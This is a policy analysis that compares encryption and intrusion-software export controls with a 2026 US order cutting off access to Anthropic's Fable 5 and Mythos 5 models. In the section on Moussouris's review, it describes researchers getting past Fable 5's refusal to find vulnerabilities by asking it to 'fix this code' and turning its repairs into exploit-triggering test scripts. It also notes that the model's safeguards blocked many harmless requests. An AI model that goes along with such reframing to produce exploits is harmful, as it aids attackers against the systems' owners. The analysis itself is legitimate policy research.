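Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but that he would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled software. The trial judge ruled against him, finding that encryption code is more functional than expressive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can justify restricting it if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The panel sent the case back to the trial court because the record did not settle whether the encryption rules met that test, and the rules had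 changed by then.

No ruling that the controls were unconstitutional survived appeal, and no appeals court decided how much evidence of danger the government needs or whether object code counts as speech. A model's weights resemble object code more than source code, since nobody reads them to learn the author's ideas. A developer who published weights would therefore have a weaker free-speech claim than Bernstein or Junger, and one who only sells remote access would have to argue that the service itself is speech. The cases help developers more on procedure. The Ninth Circuit's judges were troubled in 1999 that the controls gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline and allowed no review in court, and Lutnick's letters had all three features. But the government can still change the rules before a court finishes reviewing them, as Legion LegalTech found when Anthropic's models became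 available again.

### Countries that restricted encryption at home

France went further than the United States by regulating what its own people could use. It treated encryption as a weapon of war until 1990. A law passed that year required anyone who wanted to keep messages secret to get authorisation from the prime minister's office first. In 1996 France tried its own form of escrow, in which people could use strong encryption if an approved third party held their keys. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin abandoned this in January 1999, saying that the country needed better protection for electronic commerce and private communications. Two months later his government raised the key length limit for unrestricted use from 40 bits to 128. France removed the remaining restrictions on use in 2004.

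*Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey of national laws by the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition that opposed controls on encryption, found strong domestic restrictions in only a few countries, most of them with poor human rights records. Russia had banned unlicensed encryption by decree in 1995. In October 1999, China issued rules requiring approval for commercial encryption products. A few months later, officials explained that the rules did not cover ordinary software in which encryption was a minor feature.

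The French case shows that a democracy could pass such a law and keep it for most of a decade. It is poor evidence of whether the law worked, because encryption was also uncommon in countries without one. To enforce the law, the government had to find individual users, who could install a program without telling anyone. A government can more easily restrict a hosted AI model within its own country, because it only has to instruct the company that runs it.

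### How far the comparison with AI models holds

William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls when it liberalised encryption, sees the same mistake in the Anthropic order. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that overly strict controls push buyers towards foreign substitutes and encourage other countries to develop them. He names encryption as one of six technologies where this has happened. Brokat's rise supports his argument, and the count of 805 products is at least consistent with it. He also thinks that overly loose controls let dangerous technology reach China and Russia, and he offers no clear rule for choosing between the two errors.

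The encryption rules and the June letter were most alike in their effect on Americans. Both applied to foreigners, but the companies found it impractical to treat foreigners separately, so Netscape's American users ended up with weak encryption and Anthropic's lost access to two models altogether. The favoured customers were also similar. Banks and American-controlled firms could get strong encryption in the 1990s, and established American institutions got Mythos 5 back first in June 2026, while their partners abroad had to wait. Software companies told the National Academies' committee that they avoided criticising the encryption controls in public because the regulators had so much power over them. A developer that depends on the Commerce Department's goodwill today has the same reason to keep quiet, although OpenAI did complain.

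The comparison between encryption software and AI models is weakest on copying. Bernstein's program filled fewer than four printed pages, and anyone could carry it across a border in a book or in their head. Once a good method was public, a small company could write a product around it, so the government was trying to control thousands of potential suppliers. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and customers of a hosted model never receive a copy, so Commerce could cut off the whole world's access to two models in one evening, which it could never have done with encryption. Open-weight models are much more like the encryption software of the 1990s.

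Another difference is that a foreign bank could use 128-bit encryption to protect its customers but not to break into an American bank, whereas a cyber-capable model could be used for both. When the encryption controls failed, intelligence agencies lost access to messages they wanted to read, and when the controls worked, people abroad had less protection from thieves. Restricting a cyber-capable model could likewise deprive foreign hospitals of a useful defensive tool, but a failed restriction could lead directly to break-ins. The case for restricting such a model is therefore stronger than the case for restricting encryption ever was, and the record of the 1990s is not enough on its own to refute it.

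Delay can also bring a more lasting benefit with AI models than it did with encryption. The NSA benefited from weak encryption only while people kept using it. Defenders who use a head start to repair flaws still benefit after attackers catch up, provided that users install the patches. Under the encryption controls, ordinary users got nothing comparable in return for going without strong encryption.

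The encryption limit of 40 bits was arbitrary, but any company could check whether its product complied. Hacking ability has no such unit, and the threshold for AI models is classified. However, a company can lift restrictions on a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas export-grade encryption left obsolete settings on millions of other people's servers. If restrictions on AI models do equally lasting harm, it will more likely come from flaws that excluded organisations could have found with the model but did not.

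## What controls on intrusion software achieved

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some 40 states including the United States, Russia and most EU countries, added "intrusion software" to their common control list. Unlike the encryption rules of the 1990s, this addition dealt directly with tools for breaking into computers. The Arrangement cannot enforce its list. Each member writes the entries into its own law and decides which licences to grant.

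Britain and France proposed the new controls. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold those regimes surveillance and censorship technology (Anderson 2015, *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar*, a joint submission with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups). The controls were aimed at companies such as Gamma in Britain and Germany and Hacking Team in Italy, which sold governments spyware for monitoring people's phones and computers.

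### What the 2013 wording covered

The controls define intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either take or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. Spyware that hides on a phone and copies messages meets both requirements. So do most demonstration exploits, because people usually prove that a flaw is real by getting past the program's protections and making it run something it shouldn't, such as the Windows calculator.

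The controls covered equipment and programs specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the information required to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. When Hacking Team sold its product to a police force, the controls applied to the console that the police used to install and command the program on a suspect's phone, but not to that program.

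It was sensible to control the console rather than the intrusion software itself. Antivirus companies constantly send each other samples of malicious programs across borders, and a control on the programs would have required a licence for each sample. It would also have treated victims who took infected phones abroad as exporters. Anderson had argued in an earlier analysis that the drafters left intrusion software uncontrolled to avoid overreach. The console was also easier to control, because few customers could afford one and they relied on the seller to keep it working as phone makers improved their defences.

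### A researcher writes to a foreign vendor

The part about technology caused the most trouble for defenders. Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's software and writes a proof of concept, a small exploit that shows the flaw is real. The researcher sends it to the company privately, with an explanation of how it gets past the program's protections and how someone could build a more reliable version. Neither side plans to publish anything.

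When BIS proposed its version of the controls in 2015, it said that a researcher reporting a flaw to a vendor abroad would not need a licence to describe the flaw or send a working exploit, according to a letter from Bratus (2015), a computer security researcher at Dartmouth College. The researcher might need a licence to send an explanation that helped the vendor understand the exploit, because the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

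Bratus objected that the vendor would have to rediscover what the researcher already knew. If the vendor failed, it might release a patch that blocked the one exploit it had received but left the underlying mistake in place. The researcher could have avoided the licence by agreeing to publish the explanation, since the export rules don't cover published information. But publication is dangerous for software that runs power stations and factories, because their owners may be unable to install a patch for a long time.

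The draft also covered deemed exports, so Bratus might have needed a licence to discuss unpublished work with his own foreign graduate students. In his letter he predicted harm without measuring it, but he already knew how officials would interpret the draft in the example of the foreign vendor.

### The American draft of May 2015

The draft from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence to export the listed items anywhere except Canada. BIS promised to look favourably on sales to most American subsidiaries abroad, certain foreign business partners, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It would have judged other applications case by case, partly on human-rights grounds, and normally refused a licence for any product with zero-day or rootkit capabilities (a rootkit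 hides an intruder's presence on a machine). Applicants would have had to hand over the relevant source code on request.

The draft covered penetration testing tools, which security staff use to attack a network with its owner's permission. Iván Arce, who co-founded a company that makes such tools, gave Bratus the example of an American company whose foreign subsidiary wants to know whether its 3,000 devices have a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters owns a tool that could test them, but would have to wait days or weeks for a licence to send it to the subsidiary, while attackers are already using the flaw.

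BIS had said it knew of no defensive products other than penetration testing tools that the draft would cover. Bratus listed several, including "sandboxes", the sealed environments in which analysts run malicious programs to study them. He thought the definition of intrusion software covered a tool Cisco had released that broke into the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover victims' files. He also pointed to research programs that found flaws and wrote exploits for them automatically. Software makers valued these programs because a working exploit proves that a flaw needs fixing.

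BIS received almost 300 comments. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the objections under three headings. Many commenters found the descriptions too broad and technically inaccurate, many expected licensing to burden legitimate business heavily, and many feared that the control on technology could cripple security research. The comments were predictions, mostly from people who expected the draft rule to burden them. BIS still found them persuasive enough to abandon the draft, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

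### HP leaves the Tokyo contest

By then Japan had put the 2013 controls into its own law. On 2 September 2015 Dragos Ruiu, who organised a security conference in Tokyo, announced that Hewlett-Packard (HP) would not take part in that November's Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win money for breaking into phones. Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*, blamed HP's worries about the Japanese rules.

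HP's Zero Day Initiative bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the affected vendors. At an international contest, unpublished information about exploits had to go from a researcher to HP and then to a phone maker, possibly through several countries in an afternoon. Jewel Timpe, a senior manager at HP, told Threatpost that the company could not get licences that quickly: "There was no clear path to do that easily and quickly." *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* (Goodin, 2015) reports Ruiu's statement that HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the rules. Timpe would not confirm the figure.

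HP's withdrawal from the contest, which existed to get flaws repaired, is the best-documented case of the controls disrupting defensive work, because the company gave its reasons publicly. It also shows that the controls' effects depended heavily on how each country applied the same text. HP had sponsored Pwn2Own in Vancouver that spring and planned to return, and both Timpe and Ruiu found Canada's rules much clearer than Japan's.

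Confusion about what the rules covered made things worse. Before the Vancouver event, organisers had reportedly warned contestants that exploits were "export controlled items" and that they should consult lawyers (Help Net Security, *Pwn2Own 2015*, 2015), although the Wassenaar text did not control exploits. Companies change what they do even when they misread a rule as stricter than it is, so a drafter has to consider how a cautious lawyer will read the wording as well as what it means.

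The damage in Tokyo did not last. *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced a contest there for 1 and 2 November 2017, with more than $500,000 in prizes. That was a month before the Wassenaar members published exemptions for this kind of work, so the exemptions cannot explain the contest's return. By then HP had sold the Zero Day Initiative to Trend Micro, a security company based in Tokyo, which may have found the Japanese rules easier to handle.

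### The exemptions, and who still needed a licence

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members made three changes. They changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which better describes spyware consoles and is less likely to cover sandboxes. They exempted tools that only deliver basic software updates. Most importantly for researchers, they stopped controlling technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, whoever is responsible for getting it fixed) or "cyber incident response" (sharing necessary information about an attack with the people dealing with it).

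The United States adopted the revised list in October 2021, and the rule took effect in March 2022. The researcher in the earlier example can now send the whole package to the German company without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) states that this includes the explanation, which needed a licence under the bureau's earlier answer.

| What the researcher sends to the German company | US draft of 2015 | US rule since 2022 |
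|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw | No licence | No licence |
| The exploit | No licence | No licence |
| An unpublished explanation of how to build a reliable exploit | Licence | No licence if the purpose is to fix the flaw |
| An unpublished tool that generates and delivers such exploits | Licence | No licence |

The last row changed because BIS added an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets exporters send the listed tools to most of the world without applying for a license. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) counts China among nearly 40 countries where the exception's limits are more complicated. The version in force in August 2026, published in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, works roughly as follows.

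| Who would receive the tool | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A private company in Germany or Japan | No |
| A private company in China or Vietnam | Yes, unless it is a bank, an insurer, a medical institution or a US subsidiary, or the tool is for disclosing a flaw or responding to an incident |
| A government body in China, Saudi Arabia or another listed country | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
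| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | Yes |
| Anyone who the exporter has reason to know will use it on a system without its owner's permission | Yes |

A "government" user includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, and any utility in which the state holds at least a quarter of the voting shares. An American exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a partly state-owned Saudi power company, even with a tool to test its own defences, but does not need one to supply a Saudi bank. One company told BIS that the rule on people acting for governments would discourage it from working with foreign bug hunters, because it would first have to check each one's connections. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the rule because without it a listed government could get the tools through a consultant.

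The exemption for disclosure has a weakness that BIS cannot fix. It lets a Chinese company receive an explanation of a flaw to repair it, but China's 2021 rules require the company to report the flaw to a ministry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 12 comments on the 2021 rule, down from almost 300. This suggests that the exemptions dealt with most of the researchers' complaints, although the comment period was also shorter and people may have tired of the subject. In 2020, exporters made 980 shipments in the existing categories that the rule changed. BIS calculated that 120 of them, or about 12%, would have needed a licence. This is only a rough guide to the burden, because there were no separate figures for the new categories of hacking tools. BIS put the yearly cost of compliance at $2,520. One commenter called that a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied a better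 figure.

Many penetration testing tools contain encryption, so they fall under the older encryption rules instead of the new ones. An exporter could have avoided the new rules' ban on knowingly supplying a tool for unauthorised break-ins by adding encryption to it. BIS closed this loophole in May 2022 by adding the same ban to the encryption rules.

This rule probably does not cover a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, even though such a model looks like the most powerful exploit generator anyone has built. The listed software must be specially designed or modified to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and Anthropic trained Mythos Preview as a general model. A variant such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI adapted for hacking work, comes closer to meeting that test. Remote access is another problem, because BIS said in its 2022 answers that running penetration testing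 software from a server in the United States is not an export. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 relied on other powers.

### Did the controls restrain the spyware trade?

Hacking Team was the first real test of the controls. In July 2015 an intruder published a huge collection of the company's internal files. Its customers had included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, as well as Sudan and Russia, which were under sanctions. Many of these sales came before the controls took effect across the EU at the end of 2014, so the list is better evidence of why governments wanted controls than of the controls failing.

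In late 2014, Italy's economic development ministry used an emergency power to require a licence for Hacking Team's exports, citing human rights. The company lobbied officials, and the ministry soon backed down. In 2015, once the new controls applied, the ministry gave Hacking Team a single "global" licence that covered sales to more than 40 countries. It withdrew that licence on 31 March 2016, almost nine months after the leak, and the company then had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU.

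The ministry had the power to restrict Hacking Team but used it firmly only after the public had learned who the company's customers were. Italy's decision hurt the company but did not remove its skills from the market. Hacking Team shrank, and new owners renamed it Memento Labs in 2019. In 2025 the Russian security firm Kaspersky found Memento's spyware in attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus, and Memento's chief executive confirmed that the company had made it.

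Other European governments also approved most applications. Journalists who asked EU states for their records in 2017 found that the states had approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology since 2014 and refused only 14. The figures cover more than spyware, and they leave out companies that never applied because they expected to be refused. Even so, officials do not appear to have used the controls mainly to block exports.

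Germany provides the best evidence that the controls could hurt a seller. In 2017 researchers found spyware made by FinFisher, a company that had grown out of Gamma, on a website aimed at Turkey's opposition. The German government said it had licensed no exports of such software since 2015. Human-rights and press-freedom groups filed a criminal complaint, prosecutors searched FinFisher's offices in 2020, and the company became insolvent in 2022. In 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence, which would probably have been legal before the controls.

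Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies its control lists, and its defence ministry licenses every foreign sale by NSO Group. NSO makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone. With the ministry's approval, NSO sold Pegasus to governments, including those of Mexico and Saudi Arabia, that used it against journalists, lawyers and political opponents. Because of these sales, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its list of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence in November 2021. That same month, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its cyber companies could sell from 102 to 37.

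The Israeli government refused some customers. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Israel had blocked a sale of Pegasus to Ukraine for fear of angering Russia, and that it had used licences elsewhere to win diplomatic support. If these reports are right, the licensing system gave Israel effective control over who could buy Pegasus. Israel used that control to serve its foreign policy, which sometimes meant approving sales to governments that spied on their critics.

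Later counts show a large market. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or phone-forensics technology from companies between 2011 and 2023, 56 of them from firms based in or connected to Israel. In 2024 the Atlantic Council identified 435 companies, investors and individuals in the spyware business across 42 countries. Google reported the same year that spyware vendors were behind 35 of the 72 zero-days it knew attackers had used against its products since mid-2014.

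These counts show that the controls did not end the trade. They are weaker evidence about whether the controls slowed it, because nobody can observe how large the market would have become without them. Researchers also became much better at detecting spyware after 2013, which may explain part of the apparent growth. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that licensing damaged a few European sellers, usually after journalists or campaigners had exposed them, and that governments elsewhere could still find a supplier.

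### Germany's law on hacking tools

Export controls do not restrict the use of a tool within the exporting country. In August 2007 Germany went further by making it a crime to produce, acquire, sell or distribute a computer program "whose purpose" is to commit certain hacking offences. The penalty was up to a year in prison. Security researchers protested that the same program can be used for attack or defence, and the main developer of KisMAC, a tool for examining wireless networks, stopped work on it because of the law.

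The head of a security company, a university lecturer and a computer user challenged the law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court dismissed their complaints as inadmissible because what they were doing did not put them at risk of prosecution. The judges reasoned that a program is illegal only if someone developed or altered it intending to commit an offence, not merely because a criminal could use it. That intention must be visible in the program itself or in how its maker distributes it. Even a tester who uses malicious software lacks the criminal intent the law requires if the system's owner has given permission.

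The court's reading protected defenders, but it also meant that the law prohibited little. A careful seller can describe almost any hacking tool as a testing tool, and Germans could still download the rest from abroad. A general-purpose AI model would fall outside the law for the same reason that ordinary network scanners do. The 2009 ruling also did not end the uncertainty for researchers, which is probably why the German justice ministry drafted an explicit exemption for security research from the underlying hacking offence in late 2024. The governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it.

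### Researchers against human-rights groups

The security researchers had the better argument about the 2015 draft. They used specific tools and ordinary working relationships to show how it would slow repairs, and HP's experience in Tokyo soon gave them a real example. They also made the strong point that criminal gangs do not apply for export licences. Ruiu said the Wassenaar rules stopped "the good guys" and did nothing to the bad ones.

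The human-rights groups wanted to restrain a small industry of registered companies that sold to governments, not criminal gangs, and export law can reach such companies. They argued that a licence requirement would give officials a clear way to punish a company that sold to abusers, and the charges against FinFisher's managers support this argument. They also expected licensing to bring some transparency, but it brought less than they had hoped. The public learned about Hacking Team's customers from a thief, and about many of NSO's from researchers who examined victims' phones.

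The two sides were closer than they appeared. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), Privacy International supported the purpose of the controls but conceded that the American draft lacked strong and clear protection for research. Anderson and the five groups asked BIS to exempt mass-market security software, broadly authorise penetration testing tools for non-governmental users, and control technology only when it went to governments or was for military or police purposes. The 2021 rule follows much of this advice. If BIS had proposed a similar rule at first, researchers would have had little to oppose, and the United States might have had working controls several years sooner.

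The groups were too optimistic about the officials who would issue the licences. They wanted licensing decisions to be based on human rights, but an export licensing office also answers to ministers who want jobs, allies and intelligence. The American exception also has a gap, because it requires licences for sales to Saudi Arabia's government but ordinarily not for sales to Mexico's.

### Defining the tool or choosing the user

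The 2013 text described what a tool does. Penetration testers and spy agencies use tools that generate and deliver exploits in much the same way, so any description that covered one group's tools tended to cover the other's. Describing function had seemed more precise than asking who would use a tool, and it spared officials from judging customers. The drafters improved their definition in 2017, but most of the relief for defenders came from considering who would receive an item and for what purpose.

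Those questions are harder for officials to answer well, and answering them gives officials more power. The American exception limits that power by publishing the categories, so a hospital in Vietnam can read the rule and see that it qualifies. The June 2026 letters set out no such categories. BIS could have written an exception for AI models modeled on its existing one, with automatic access for defined groups of defenders and a ban on knowingly helping anyone break into a system without permission.

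Such an exception would still depend on checking that users are who they claim to be. An exporter of penetration testing software usually has few enough customers to get to know them, but an AI company may have millions. On the other hand, NSO has said that it cannot see whom its customers target, so abuse could continue until someone found evidence of it on a victim's phone. The host of an AI model can see every prompt, which makes it easier to discover that the wrong person was given access and to correct the mistake, provided the company and the government both want to.

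## What the June 2026 shutdown did to defenders

Security researchers opposed the American draft rule on intrusion software mostly by predicting harm, because it never took effect. The order against Anthropic took effect, so its critics could look for actual harm. No customer could use Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June 2026, and none could use Mythos 5 for the first two weeks of that period. The public evidence about how this affected security work is nearly all testimony, and little of it describes work that stopped.

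### Who lost which model

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the shutdown began. Security teams without special access could use it, but its safeguards blocked requests to find vulnerabilities, along with many harmless requests that looked similar. Claude passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026), which stayed online throughout the shutdown. A hospital's security officer who asked Claude to check a program for flaws may therefore have got an answer from Opus 4.8 on both 11 June and 13 June. The public mainly lost Fable's help with general programming and automation, including some defensive work such as repairing faulty code.

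Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to only a small number of Glasswing partners, also three days earlier. Anthropic wrote in its 12 June statement that the order would not affect its other models. That should include Mythos Preview, which partners had been using since the spring. Journalists often wrote that "Mythos" had gone offline without distinguishing between the two models. If partners did keep Mythos Preview, they lost an upgrade but could go on searching for flaws with the older version.

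Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, but Mayer Brown notes that that day's letter exempted nobody from the licence requirement for Fable 5, so they waited four more days for that model.

| Group | Lost on 12 June | When access returned | Strong models they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, including most security teams | Fable 5 | 1 July | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
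| US institutions on the government's list | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 if they had it | Mythos 5 from 26 June, Fable 5 from 1 July | Apparently Mythos Preview, for Glasswing partners |
| Other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 if they had it | Fable 5 from 1 July, Mythos 5 at various later dates | Apparently Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both | Mythos 5 from 26 June, Fable 5 after 30 June | Anthropic's older models |

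The remaining models were worse by different amounts on different tasks. Mosk cites ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Opus 4.8 38.1. The gap is large, but only Glasswing partners had ever been able to use a Mythos model to write exploits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not an alternative, because the public got it only after Fable 5 had returned.

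### The executives' letter

Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter, published on 14 June, asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories included the chief executive of the security firm Sophos, a co-founder of Veracode, the Google engineer who founded a testing service for open-source software, and a former chief responsible AI officer of the NSA. By 16 June nearly 150 people had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

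The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". They argued that the reported bypass only let people review code for security, which GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi could also do. They wrote that Chinese models were only months behind and that China's government probably had better ones in private. They considered it dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason.

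Their evidence was mainly their own experience. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits and training. This supports what they wrote about other models, but it also suggests they could keep working without Fable 5.

Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". He also pointed out that most defenders could not have used Mythos even without the order. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

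Korman had found a tension in the letter. If other models could do everything Fable 5 did, the shutdown kept nothing from attackers, but it also did defenders little harm beyond the trouble of switching. If Fable 5 was much better, defenders lost something valuable, but officials also had more reason to worry. The letter is consistent if read as claiming only that Fable 5 was somewhat better than its rivals and that the government had no good reason to remove it. In that case, 18 days without it probably did only modest damage.

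Some executives claimed greater harm. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that the suspension "weakens defenses" and created a massive imbalance because attackers do not follow such policies. His quoted remarks include no example of an attack or a missed flaw.

### What Moussouris and Stamos found in the research

Katie Moussouris read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to check open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, for vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers instead told the models to "fix this code", the models repaired it, and the researchers turned the repairs into scripts that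 test the patches, by hand and in several steps.

A script that tests a patch usually has to trigger the original flaw, so it can also serve as a small demonstration attack. This is why Amazon's researchers could regard the technique as a bypass, while Moussouris considered it ordinary maintenance. She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day, and that Anthropic could not block the technique without making the model worse at repairs.

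In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos assessed Amazon's research after reviewing an analysis of it, though not necessarily the paper itself. He said Amazon got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write individual demonstrations. By his account, Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do what Mythos does best, which is to work for hours through something as large as the Linux kernel and then write complete, working attacks. Stamos thought any rules should concentrate on complete attacks, because finding flaws had already become cheap.

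He overstated his case when he said that GPT-5.5 would do even this larger kind of work without refusing. OpenAI had reported that the ordinary version refused to write an exploit for a single published flaw. His narrower claim, that the bypass added little, fits Anthropic's own tests, in which even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models, could reproduce the demonstration from Amazon's report.

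Hendrix also asked what a security officer at a hospital or utility could have done with Fable 5 the previous Wednesday that was now impossible. Stamos named no task such an officer had been unable to finish, but he regretted losing the model for automating security operations and attack detection, where it had looked promising. He said people were "really lucky" that it had been out for only about a week, since companies had not had time to build it into important systems. He expected that severe outages would have followed around the world if the government had pulled Opus 4.8 instead, because most companies had never tested a backup.

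Stamos's testimony is some of the most useful about the immediate harm because he had reason to make the harm sound large. He was campaigning against the order and was chief product officer of Corridor, an AI security start-up. He still acknowledged that the damage was limited, which he attributed to timing.

### Looking for work that stopped

Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, made the clearest claim of a specific loss. It told the court that it had lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development", according to The Star, and called the harm immediate and irreparable. The company was still integrating Fable 5 into its products at the time, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Its case shows that a sudden shutdown can disrupt a business, but provides little evidence about the effect on security teams.

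Moussouris, Stamos and the executives quoted by SC Media did not name any audit that stopped, flaw that went unreported or patch that came late. Their silence is weak evidence that no such harm occurred. Companies seldom disclose gaps in their defences, and a Glasswing partner hoping to get onto the government's list had an extra reason not to complain.

British accounts are mostly about the future. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* describes "widespread disruption", but its only example is Legion. Ben Lipczynski, a director at the software-support firm Origina, said a tool that a foreign government can remove is "an operational risk". Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs APIContext, said nationality rules fit badly with companies whose developers, suppliers and customers are in many countries. Neither described a task his company had been unable to finish. The article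 also reports that Fable 5 came back with nationality checks, but in its announcement Anthropic mentioned no such checks and said users globally would get the model.

CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on US-European relations, argued that the shutdown had hurt defenders and angered Europeans. But it relied on Moussouris's assessment and gave no example from a European security team. The evidence from Asia is even thinner, because it shows who had been admitted to Glasswing but not what they lost in June. The Financial Times, as cited in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, reported that partners in India, Japan and South Korea had joined early that month. CX Today adds that Japanese banks were reportedly among them.

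Many foreign defenders had no access to Mythos even before the shutdown. Anthropic had left British banks out of its June expansion, and OpenAI was offering them GPT-5.5-Cyber instead, according to Cybertzar's *UK banks offered access to OpenAI’s GPT-5.5* (2026). The telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join Glasswing, as TechRadar's *‘AI is changing cyber security fast'* reports. For most British companies, Anthropic's choice of partners was a bigger obstacle to using Mythos than Lutnick's letter.

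### Who got Mythos 5 back

The government has not publicly named the more than 100 American institutions it readmitted on 26 June. The vulnerability-disclosure group disclose.io, in *Policy Pulse* (2026), objected that officials were deciding case by case, behind a sealed annex, with no visible way to appeal. Press reports and the terms of the letter still allow some conclusions about who was on the list.

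Foreign banks and foreign operators of power, water and telephone networks were not on the list of organizations that regained access. American banks could have been on it. JPMorganChase was one of Glasswing's first partners, but nobody has confirmed that it was on the list. The list included government agencies, according to Semafor, so an American agency that responds to cyberattacks might have regained access while its counterparts abroad waited.

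It is less clear whether the exemption covered open-source maintainers. The Linux Foundation may have qualified, since it is American and had been a Glasswing partner from the start. But the exemption covered listed institutions and "their foreign national employees", and many maintainers are volunteers living abroad. A volunteer in Germany is not an employee of the American foundation that supports the project, so on a plain reading, the letter did not let that person use Mythos 5.

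Foreign partners waited longer than 18 days. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, but Anthropic said that day it was still working with the government to expand access to other partners at home and abroad. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations for some time afterwards, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

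That agency is ENISA. It had been negotiating with Anthropic since late May and did not yet have access to Mythos in early June, when press reports said it did. The European Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The June order probably caused part of the delay, but the two sides had also spent months arguing over what kind of access ENISA would get and how much. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly did not get it either, although it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

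ENISA did have other strong models from OpenAI, which had already given it GPT-5.6-Cyber and also gave it GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA's access to Mythos 5 does not let a Belgian hospital or a Spanish water company run the model on its own systems. The Commission and ENISA are working on a European plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform they hope to have ready by the end of 2026.

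### What excluded defenders get from other people's patches

Organisations without Mythos probably kept benefiting from fixes to shared software during the shutdown, because Microsoft and the other large partners apparently still had Mythos Preview. By June the Glasswing firms were disclosing more than four times as many flaws as in an average month of 2025, according to Mosk.

Each disclosure also adds work for the people who install patches. Vendors often combine several repairs in one update, so four times the flaws does not mean four times the updates, but a small hospital still has more changes to test before installing them. Patches also help attackers find the flaws, so an excluded organisation can be more exposed for the first few weeks, until it installs them, but safer in the long run.

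Other companies' patches do not fix flaws in a telephone company's own billing system, in the programs that connect a power station's old controllers to its newer ones, or in how an organisation has set up an otherwise sound product. Someone has to examine each system to find these flaws, and foreign operators were among those who could not use Mythos 5 to do it.

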